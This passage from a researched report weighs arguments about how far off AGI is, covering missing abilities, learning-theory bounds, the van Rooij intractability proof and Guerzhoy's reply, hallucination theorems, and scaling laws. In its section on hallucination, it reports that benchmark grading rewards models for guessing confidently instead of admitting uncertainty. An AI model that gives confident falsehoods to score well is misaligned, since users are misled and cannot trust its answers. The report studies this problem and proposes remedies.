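- **Continual learning:** going on learning after training ends.
- **Learning from video:** learning how the world works by watching it.
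- **Data efficiency:** learning from as few examples as people need.
- **Generalisation:** coping with situations unlike those in the training data.
- **Reliability:** being right 99.999% of the time when a job requires it.

Bouchard thinks that language models have made no progress on any of these abilities. The claim is too strong for planning, at least for tasks done on a computer, since coding agents now divide projects into parts and revise their plans when something fails. It is more plausible for continual learning.

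A new employee may take months to learn which customers prefer a phone call and which rules her manager ignores, and she then keeps that knowledge. A language model can read notes about these things before each task, but it will miss anything that nobody thought to write down. Training the model further as it works could help it learn these things, but it can also damage old skills, because the same numbers inside a neural network contribute to many abilities. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, but this takes a lot of computation and still doesn't let a model learn from an afternoon's work as a person does.

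It is less clear that AGI must learn this way. A system with very long prompts and good notes might do most jobs without such learning, and one of Bouchard's readers argued that AI need not match people at everything because it is so much faster and cheaper. This reasoning is more convincing for short, well-documented tasks than for jobs in which experience matters most.

Reliability is a problem because mistakes add up. Suppose a task has 200 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent will succeed only 13% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.995% of the time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used similar reasoning against language models, treating each token as a step that might take the answer off course.

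This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it detected and fixed 95% of its mistakes, it would complete the 200-step task about 90% of the time. So an agent could become much more reliable by learning to check its work, even if it made as many initial mistakes.

The history of self-driving cars suggests how long reliability can take. Brooks recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that his vehicle had driven itself along a motorway near Munich at 90 km/h. Waymo's public service in Phoenix began 33 years later, and only within a limited area. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also compared language models to self-driving cars in 2023. He said that if the models' economic effects were disappointing, the most likely reason would be unreliability, though he did not expect them to be disappointing. If general AI took as long as self-driving cars to get from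 a striking demonstration to dependable use, the delay would be decades.

LeCun's main proposal is that systems should learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what will happen, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about a hundred thousand of them, but a video has far too many possible next frames to do the same. A program that predicts each pixel tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur. A system that predicts abstract descriptions could also plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

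LeCun agrees with Bouchard that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need new ideas. But he has generally spoken of reaching it in years or decades, not centuries. He thinks he knows roughly what is missing and how to look for it, though he may be wrong about that.

Bouchard does not predict that AGI is centuries away either, and thinks it is hopeless even to guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away. Bouchard notes that someone who extrapolated from the lack of progress on these problems might conclude that each would take centuries, but that this would project a trend without understanding its cause.

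### How quickly a new approach could spread

Despite this uncertainty, Bouchard has put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%, partly because researchers would have to both discover a new approach and turn it into a working AGI in that time.

A reader replied that in 2018 only a few papers were about language models of the modern kind. By 2025 companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and the models could pass graduate-level exams in many fields and solve new olympiad problems. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. The reader added that a new approach would have advantages that language models lacked in 2018, including far more computing power and better software.

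Bouchard answered with an example that took longer. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's settings, dates from 1970, but deep learning became famous only in 2012, because of the network AlexNet. Bouchard also thinks that unfashionable ideas struggle to get funding, and that much of today's software would be useless to an approach unlike deep learning.

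Backpropagation and language models differ mainly in what was available when the idea appeared. Backpropagation was discovered before there were fast chips and large collections of data, while the developers of language models already had both. A new approach would have them too, even if it needed different software. It could therefore develop at closer to the pace of language models, unless it needed some resource that nobody has yet produced. But this affects only the time between discovering an idea and using it, and the discovery itself could still take a century.

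Bouchard's two positions are also hard to reconcile. Being almost certain that the missing discoveries will take more than seven years requires some estimate of how long they will take, which Bouchard says nobody can make.

### From a missing idea to centuries

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen sets out more explicitly what a long wait would depend on. He argues that people will probably build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. He thinks that we don't have enough of these ideas yet, that few people are looking for them, and that many have to be found in order because each depends on earlier ones. More chips would not help much in finding them, and extra researchers can only speed up a sequence so much. By AGI he means a system that can keep discovering new things and so change the world as humanity has, which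 is more than matching a competent person at nearly all tasks.

In 2023 he gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. This leaves roughly half the probability for dates after the early 2080s and for never. He leaves this much because civilisation might collapse or agree not to build AGI, and because AGI might be extremely hard. He stresses that the numbers are rough guesses.

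Benson-Tilsen rejects the common claim that nothing now stands in the way of AGI. He points out that bridges stand because engineers know how to build them, not because nothing prevents them from standing. He is also unimpressed by researchers' claims to have supplied a missing ingredient. For example, programs have learned Go by playing against themselves, but he thinks the play through which children learn contains many more ideas. He accepts that the success of language models should shorten timelines somewhat, but he thinks people should also conclude that the tasks the models perform need less general intelligence than everyone had assumed.

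In their debate, Demski replied that developers had already changed their methods substantially twice in four years, first by training models on human judgements of the models' answers, then by training them on problems with checkable solutions. A model that only imitates human text can learn little beyond what people write, but a model rewarded for correct answers can go further. Demski added that AI researchers can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every obstacle, and an AI that was good enough at research could help with the remaining ones. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified inferring from past successes that AI would also succeed at tasks that require real creativity.

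Neither of them knows how many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe the total time for several events that happen one after another. In this model, each idea arrives at random with the same average wait, and researchers can start on each idea only after finding the previous one. The table gives the median number of years until the final idea arrives.

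| Ideas still needed | 5 years each on average | 15 years each | 170 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 118 |
| 3 | 13 | 40 | 455 |
| 6 | 28 | 85 | 964 |
| 20 | 98 | 295 | 3,344 |

The programmer John Carmack has guessed that about six insights are missing. Finding them could take 28 years or almost a thousand, depending on the average wait for each.

The 170-year column uses AI Impacts' figure for open mathematical conjectures. If AGI requires even one discovery of that kind, the median is over a century away. But famous conjectures are a biased sample, because many became famous by resisting proof for so long, and most problems that mathematicians solved in a few months have been forgotten.

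The waits between advances in deep learning have been much shorter. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the transformer (the network design behind most language models) in 2017, and o1 in 2024. Benson-Tilsen could object that these are not the kind of ideas he means. His own examples of significant ideas include probability distributions, gradient descent and universal computation. The mathematical theory of probability dates from 1654, gradient descent from 1847 and universal computation from 1936, roughly one or two centuries apart. But many thousands of people are now trying to build an intelligent machine, while hardly anyone was in 1847.

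The estimate also depends on whether researchers must find the ideas one at a time. If they could pursue 20 ideas at once, each with an average wait of 15 years, the median time to find them all would be about 51 years, compared with 295 years if they had to find them in sequence. To forecast centuries from a moderate wait per idea, a forecaster needs a long list of ideas and a reason why they must come one at a time.

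Being unsure how many ideas are missing does not justify a median centuries away. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to need 1, 3, 6 or 20 more ideas, found one after another, and that each takes 15 years on average. She should give AGI an 18% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 24% chance of taking more than 200, with a median of about 62 years. If she were certain that it needed 20, her median would be 295 years and she could almost rule out AGI this century.

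People discussing the 2022 post argued over which of these attitudes was the humble one. Critics said that a median hundreds of years away required near-certainty that AGI was not coming soon. The contributor replied that a short median requires similar confidence that AGI won't come late, so an appeal to humility counts against both. This is a fair reply to someone confident of AGI by 2030, but it gives no reason to choose the long list over the short one. Demski, who gave about a 50% chance of AI that could rapidly improve itself by 2029, acknowledged that such estimates shift easily. He said that over the previous few years his median had been decades away or only a few years away, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

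## What learning theory proves about how hard learning is

A proof that machines cannot learn what AGI requires would remain valid, whereas lists of missing abilities go out of date as developers find ways around them. Researchers in computational learning theory, a field the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, have proved many results about how much data and computation learning takes, and skeptics have cited several of them against AGI. Every proof relies on assumptions about the learner and what it has to learn, so the dispute is mostly about whether those assumptions hold for the tasks people do.

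A proof that learning is too hard for machines can be checked against humans, who learn to talk, reason and do jobs within about twenty years. If the proof implies that humans can't do this, at least one of its assumptions is false for humans, and that assumption may be false for machines as well.

### How many examples are enough

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. In the simplest case, the learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It receives independent random examples with their correct answers and picks any rule that fits them all. With (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

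The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε.
2. The chance that it fits *m* independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. That chance is no more than δ once *m* reaches (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that still fits is then a good one.

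A spam filter might check each message for 20 particular words. Each candidate rule requires, forbids or ignores each word, so there are 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion. For 99% confidence that its error rate is no higher than 5%, the filter needs at most 532 examples, even though the 20 words can occur in more than a million combinations. So few are enough because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

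The same formula gives a far larger number of examples for a large language model. A network with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If every combination of parameter values counts as a candidate rule, ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹³. With ε = 0.01, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ examples are enough. That is about 28 times the 40 trillion tokens in the large datasets of 2025, and tokens from the same document aren't independent examples.

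The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may also be enough, so a skeptic can't conclude from it that such a network cannot learn well from the available data. Similarly, a cook who knows that four hours is long enough to roast any turkey can't infer that a small one will still be raw after two.

The number is so high because the theorem has to hold for any source of examples, and even for a learner that picks the worst of the rules that fit. It also counts two settings of the network as different rules even when they give identical answers. A learner that prefers simple rules can need far fewer examples. Suppose we fix a code for describing rules before seeing any data, and the learner finds a rule that fits the examples and takes *b* bits to describe. The formula then uses *b* × ln 2 in place of ln|H|. If a billion bits were enough to describe what the trained network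 does, about 70 billion examples would be enough. Researchers still disagree about why training tends to find rules that work on new cases.

Other theorems do give a minimum number of examples that a learner needs. They use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "a message is spam if it is longer than some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single message either way but can't label the shorter of two messages as spam and the longer one as genuine. If the VC dimension is *d*, then for some source of examples every learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*/ε. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026), a set of lecture notes, covers this lower bound and two other negative results, and discusses what each implies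 for AGI.

The bound limits learning only for the hardest sources of examples, which consist of unrelated facts, so that knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. People's work includes some facts like this, such as customers' phone numbers, but it mostly has patterns. To argue from the bound that AGI is far off, a skeptic would have to show that human tasks are close to the worst case.

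The brain also has far more settings than a lifetime's experience seems able to determine. It has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Even if each stored only one bit, the first formula would give about 7 × 10¹⁵ examples for an error rate of 1%. A person would need nearly three million examples per second for eighty years to collect that many. People learn anyway, because evolution has made some rules much easier for them to learn than others, so their brains don't choose arbitrarily among all possible wirings. People can also choose their examples, for instance by asking questions, while the learner in the theorem has to use whatever examples it is given.

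Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model needs. This is good evidence that current training methods are wasteful. It is also evidence that a better method exists, since children use one.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved the best-known "no free lunch" theorem for learning in 1996. The theorem shows that no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

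For example, suppose that berries are either red or green and either shiny or dull. There are then four kinds of berry, and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. Ana knows whether three of the kinds are poisonous and has to predict the fourth, dull green berries. Whatever she knows about the other three, exactly two rules fit, and dull green berries are poisonous under one and safe under the other. If all 16 rules are equally likely, she has a 50% chance of being right however she decides.

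Ana looks for a rule that depends on at most one feature, such as "red berries are poisonous" or "all berries are safe". If none fits, she predicts that the fourth kind is safe. Ben always predicts the opposite of Ana.

| Which rules could be true | Ana is right | Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 that depend on at most one feature | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The other 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

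Across all 16 rules, Ana and Ben are equally good. If poison depends on at most one feature, Ana is never wrong and Ben is never right. She needs simple rules to be more likely than complex ones, but she doesn't need to know which simple rule is true.

With more features, the average becomes even less like the real world. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 2^1,048,576 rules. Fewer than 2^1,001 of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less, which is about the length of a sentence. Almost all the rules in the average therefore have no pattern that anyone could state. Animals would not have evolved to learn in a world like that, because past experience would be no guide to new cases.

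The theorem shows that no algorithm is best for every problem. Grigoryan warns in notes for students that people often misread this as showing that no better algorithm exists for the problem they care about. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI (2021)* also lists "free lunch" results for some other settings, such as problems with continuous inputs, where the theorem's conclusion fails.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, cited the no free lunch theorem in an essay arguing that an explosion of machine intelligence is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for some kind of problem. But human intelligence is specialised in the same sense, since a physicist's performance averaged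 over all possible problems is no better than random guessing. The theorem doesn't hold humans back because they face only problems from this world, and the same would be true of an AGI.

*The Relativity of AGI (2026)* argues more formally that nobody can define general intelligence without specifying a distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks the system will face and how often. A system could qualify as an AGI under one distribution but not another. The paper also uses results by Gödel and Alfred Tarski to argue that a system cannot certify itself as an AGI. These are objections to careless claims about AGI, and the paper says that it does not argue against progress in AI. A definition that refers to the tasks people do already specifies a distribution, though a vague one. Humans have general intelligence even though they can't certify it in this way either.

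### The proof by van Rooij and colleagues

A learner can have plenty of data and still take too long to find a rule that fits it. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is intractable if every method takes time that grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable, and therefore infeasible.

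They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can freely draw error-free examples from a distribution D of situations, each paired with a behaviour a person might show in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do.

"Roughly" sets a very low standard. Suppose that in each situation, 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are ones a person might show. A program that chose at random would succeed 0.4% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat this by some margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*, the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than this.

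The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets random strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true and has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation, even though the two possibilities are so different that it looks easy.

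Van Rooij's team then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves Dr Ingenia's problem in a tractable amount of time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the learning method several times on examples from the puzzle, and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
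5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a tractable amount of time. Since that is impossible, the learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems decoys. They argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because combining the abilities tractably would amount to solving the same intractable problem. But they accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they think a human-like machine is possible in principle.

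The paper refers to decades, but if its proof worked, it would support the conclusion that this kind of learning will never produce AGI, because even centuries of waiting would hardly help. Suppose the computation required doubles with every extra bit in the description of a situation. Computing power for the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, which would allow fewer than two extra bits annually. A century of such growth would add about 180 bits, enough for 23 characters of text.

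### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the most important objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, but thinks the reduction goes wrong when it gives the puzzle to the learning method. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail completely on the puzzle, which would not be a contradiction.

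The proof works if the learning method has to succeed on every such distribution, as the appendix to the original paper assumes. But it then shows only that no tractable method can learn everything, which researchers had known since Valiant's work in the 1980s. This result would apply to AGI only if human behaviour were among the things that no tractable method can learn.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to image classification. The mathematics doesn't depend on any feature of human behaviour, so we could replace situations with photographs, and behaviours with the labels in ImageNet, the collection that AlexNet learned to classify in 2012. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. It would also show that learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale is intractable,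 even though this is trivially easy to learn.

Human behaviour has much more structure than an arbitrary distribution. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly write grammatical sentences. A learner whose design suits this structure has a good inductive bias. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes it tractable to learn.

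A more modest repair would find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, but Guerzhoy argues that this part has to be one that matters. People can follow complicated procedures, and some procedures are designed to be impossible to infer from their results. If a spy encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner can predict the encrypted text without the key, but nobody would expect an AGI to do that, because other people can't either. The task may also become easy if the data include the spy's working.

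The original paper's proof doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. The paper presents its idealised conditions as a way to establish one, since real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and their problem should therefore be at least as hard as hers. But the proof also makes her problem harder by requiring success on distributions that have nothing to do with people.

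Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still admits the outputs of cryptographic functions and text that no human would write. Van Rooij has not withdrawn the conclusion. Her 2026 article with Olivia Guest about combining psychology with AI, cited on the Radboud University news page *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, still describes AI systems as decoys. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but he does not claim to have proved that AGI is tractable, and human-like behaviour could still turn out to be intractable to learn.

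A system only has to beat chance to meet the proof's low bar. A chatbot's answer to a question is usually sensible, while a random string of characters almost never is. The proof's defenders say that existing systems fail to meet the bar, and cite tests in which AI systems behave differently from people, but a system can do that and still beat chance. They could reply that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the complexity of situations, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute it. This is correct, but for the same reason the theorem cannot show that machines will fail at the level of complexity that people deal with.

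### Would the proof rule out people?

Some process produced human minds without an astronomical amount of computation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this against claims of intractability in general. Such claims rely on assumptions like P ≠ NP, which is roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. If P ≠ NP is true and implies that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. It could still have happened, and we would find ourselves on the planet where it did. But Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

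A defender of the 2024 proof could answer that evolution had no target. It might have produced many kinds of intelligence, and ours happened to appear, whereas Dr Ingenia has to match human behaviour in particular. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the proof less relevant to AGI, because a machine can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a competent person without behaving like one. For example, a chess program that plays better than any human does not match human behaviour.

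Children are a harder case for the defender, because they do have to match the people around them, at least in language, and they learn to do so in a few years from the examples they hear. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't have to learn from arbitrary distributions. Languages have the kind of structure that children's brains are good at learning. The proof lets Dr Ingenia use any learning method, including one that starts with the same advantages as a child, so it doesn't help the defender to object that evolution gave children a head start.

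### Why language models make things up

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will make some such errors even if the text contains none.

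Their proof compares writing with judging. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and write V for the number of valid ones and E for the number of errors. A language model gives each statement a probability. We can turn it into a judge by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E. To test the judge, we draw half the statements from the training text and half at random from the errors. Kalai's team show that

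(rate of writing errors) ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging) − V/E − (calibration gap).

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model writes statements it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those statements appear in the training text. The gap is usually small after a model's initial training, because reducing it improves the model's score on its training task.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of mistake:

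1. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *q* of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least *q* of what it writes.
2. Suppose the judge rejects a fraction *r* of the training text, because the model gives those statements low probabilities. If there is no calibration gap, the model also writes low-probability statements a fraction *r* of the time. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least *r* − V/E, must be errors.
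3. The model therefore writes errors at a rate of at least *q* + *r* − V/E. The test is half valid statements and half errors, so the judge's rate of misjudging is (*q* + *r*)/2, and *q* + *r* is twice that.

A model will write falsehoods about any subject on which it can't tell truth from falsehood. Birthdays are the clearest case, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a fifth of the birthday questions in the training data concern people who come up only once. We can estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people the model has never come across. The model can only guess their birthdays, and it will nearly always guess wrong. With a billion training examples and no calibration gap, the exact theorem gives an error rate of at least 19%, to the nearest percent.

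The theorem applies to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable in general. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them entirely by answering the questions it covers and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the program would be badly calibrated as a model of text, and a large calibration gap makes the lower bound vanish.

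"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations survive later training mainly because of how developers grade models. It examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will score higher on these than one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 80% sure then does better to abstain, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains.

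People can't know the birthdays of strangers either, so the bound doesn't describe an ability that humans have and machines lack. Humans escape it because they can say they don't know or look the date up instead of guessing, and they learn to do so because confident mistakes are embarrassing. Developers can train models to do the same, though the previous section's evidence about reliability suggests developers still have more work to do.

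*Innovation (2026)* points out that in the earlier framework, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a statement counts as a fact only if it could occur in the documents that supply the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. A machine that discovered a new theorem would be hallucinating by this definition. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting the researcher choose which statements count as errors. But citing the 2024 bound to show that models cannot be trusted requires care, because its definition of hallucination includes some true statements.

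### Limits of one kind of model

Some errors come from the type of model. The dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. Kalai's team give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The two words before the gap are "out of" in both sentences, so such a model must be wrong at least half the time on this pair.

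A skeptic in 1990 could have proved this about the dominant models of the time. The proof would have been a poor reason to expect slow progress, because later models can use much longer stretches of text. Letter counting is a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one.

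Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they imply. The examples below are his.

| Kind of limit | What the skeptic claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program could do it | Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem |
| Complexity | A program would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Learnability | A suitable program exists, but no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data | The proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
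| Representation | This kind of model cannot express it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Human language is not a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

The frame problem is working out what stays the same when something changes. A woman who moves a cup doesn't need to check whether the walls are still the same colour. Finding the exact answer is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy notes that nobody claims people always find it, and a machine that made about as many mistakes as people do would be good enough for AGI.

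Many of the arguments in this report are about learnability. One is LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough neural network can represent almost any function, so it could in principle contain a model of the world, and the question is whether training on text would produce one. Judea Pearl's argument about reasoning from cause to effect is also about learnability. Neither argument includes a proof that the learning is infeasible.

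Some skeptics argue that AGI is impossible, not merely distant. *Why machines will still not rule the world (2026)* defends the thesis of Landgrebe and Smith's book, that AGI would require a mathematical model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Because the essay argues for this stronger claim, it would be a mistake to cite it in support of "centuries". In response to people who point to rising benchmark scores, the essay cites recent audits that found fault with how researchers measure them. If the audits are right, the scores are weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming more general, but a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

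None of these results gives a rate of progress or a number of years. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

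## What trained systems have achieved without such proofs

Guerzhoy's expectation that a working system would come before a proof fits the recent history of machine learning. Engineers have built systems that learn well, and theorists are still working out why.

### Networks large enough to memorise their data

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave a random label to each of 50,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Standard image-recognition networks still learned every label. With no pattern to find, they must have memorised the photographs, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Trained on the true labels, the same networks again fitted the training set perfectly, but the best of them also classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

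Many guarantees in learning theory depend on how many rules a learner can choose between. A network that can fit random labels can choose almost any rule, so those guarantees set no useful limit on its errors on new data, yet such networks still predicted new data accurately.

Textbooks had also taught that a model with too many adjustable settings would fit the noise in its data and do badly on new cases. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again. At the peak, the model has roughly one way to fit all the examples, usually an irregular one. A larger model has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find a smoother one.

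Theorists can now partly explain why large networks generalise. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that these networks tend towards simple rules but can still learn complex ones when needed to fit the data. Bounds based on the length of a rule's description can then explain the generalisation. But nobody can yet take a network design and a dataset and calculate which abilities will result. The theory of 2016 gave no reason to expect the next ten years of progress, so a missing explanation is poor evidence that progress will be slow. It isn't evidence of fast progress either, since without a theory nobody can say where the method will stop working.

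### Scaling laws

Engineers found regularities that they could use without a full explanation. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its computation. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error due to limited size and limited data.

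In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies their constants to two DeepMind models trained with roughly the same amount of computation.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
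| Error due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted error | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size but was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it performed better than Gopher.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the original fit was poor. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these, Chinchilla's predicted error is 1.97. More parameters and data could remove 0.16 of that, compared with 0.25 under the old constants. Both versions assume that the model sees each text only once, but Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that developers can use the same text about four times before its value drops much.

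Under the corrected formula, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla, trained on ten times the text, would take a hundred times the computation and reduce the error from 1.97 to 1.89. This is equivalent to choosing the next token from 6.6 equally likely options instead of 7.2. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the larger model could debug a program.

One reason is that the formula averages over ordinary text, most of which is easy to predict, while an ability may depend on a few difficult tokens. Small improvements on each part of a task can also produce a sudden improvement on the whole task. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises from 80% to 98%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 82%.

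There is also no known level of error at which a model becomes an AGI. Human-level error is a poor threshold, since Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI has published how its models' prediction of text has improved over time and suggested using this to help pace AI development. Such figures could show whether progress is speeding up, but not how much more is needed to reach AGI.

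### Learning from prompts and from checkable answers

Training models to predict text also produced a way of learning that developers had not deliberately built in. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, relies partly on a simple mechanism in which some components of language models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

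Copying from training data can't fully explain what trained systems achieve. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on prompts that each contained examples from a different, randomly chosen linear function. When they gave it examples from a function it had never seen, it predicted new values almost as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem. The trained network could learn new functions from examples, though only within the family of functions it was trained on. A model also loses what it learns this way when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it.

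Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the method behind o1, changes the model's parameters. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, the model attempts a problem with a known answer, say, 16 times. If four attempts succeed, they score above the average of the 16, and training makes their steps more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. If all 16 fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so the method needs both a reliable check and a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the method raised one model's score on a school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

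Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, credited such methods with large gains, mostly without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in under a year.

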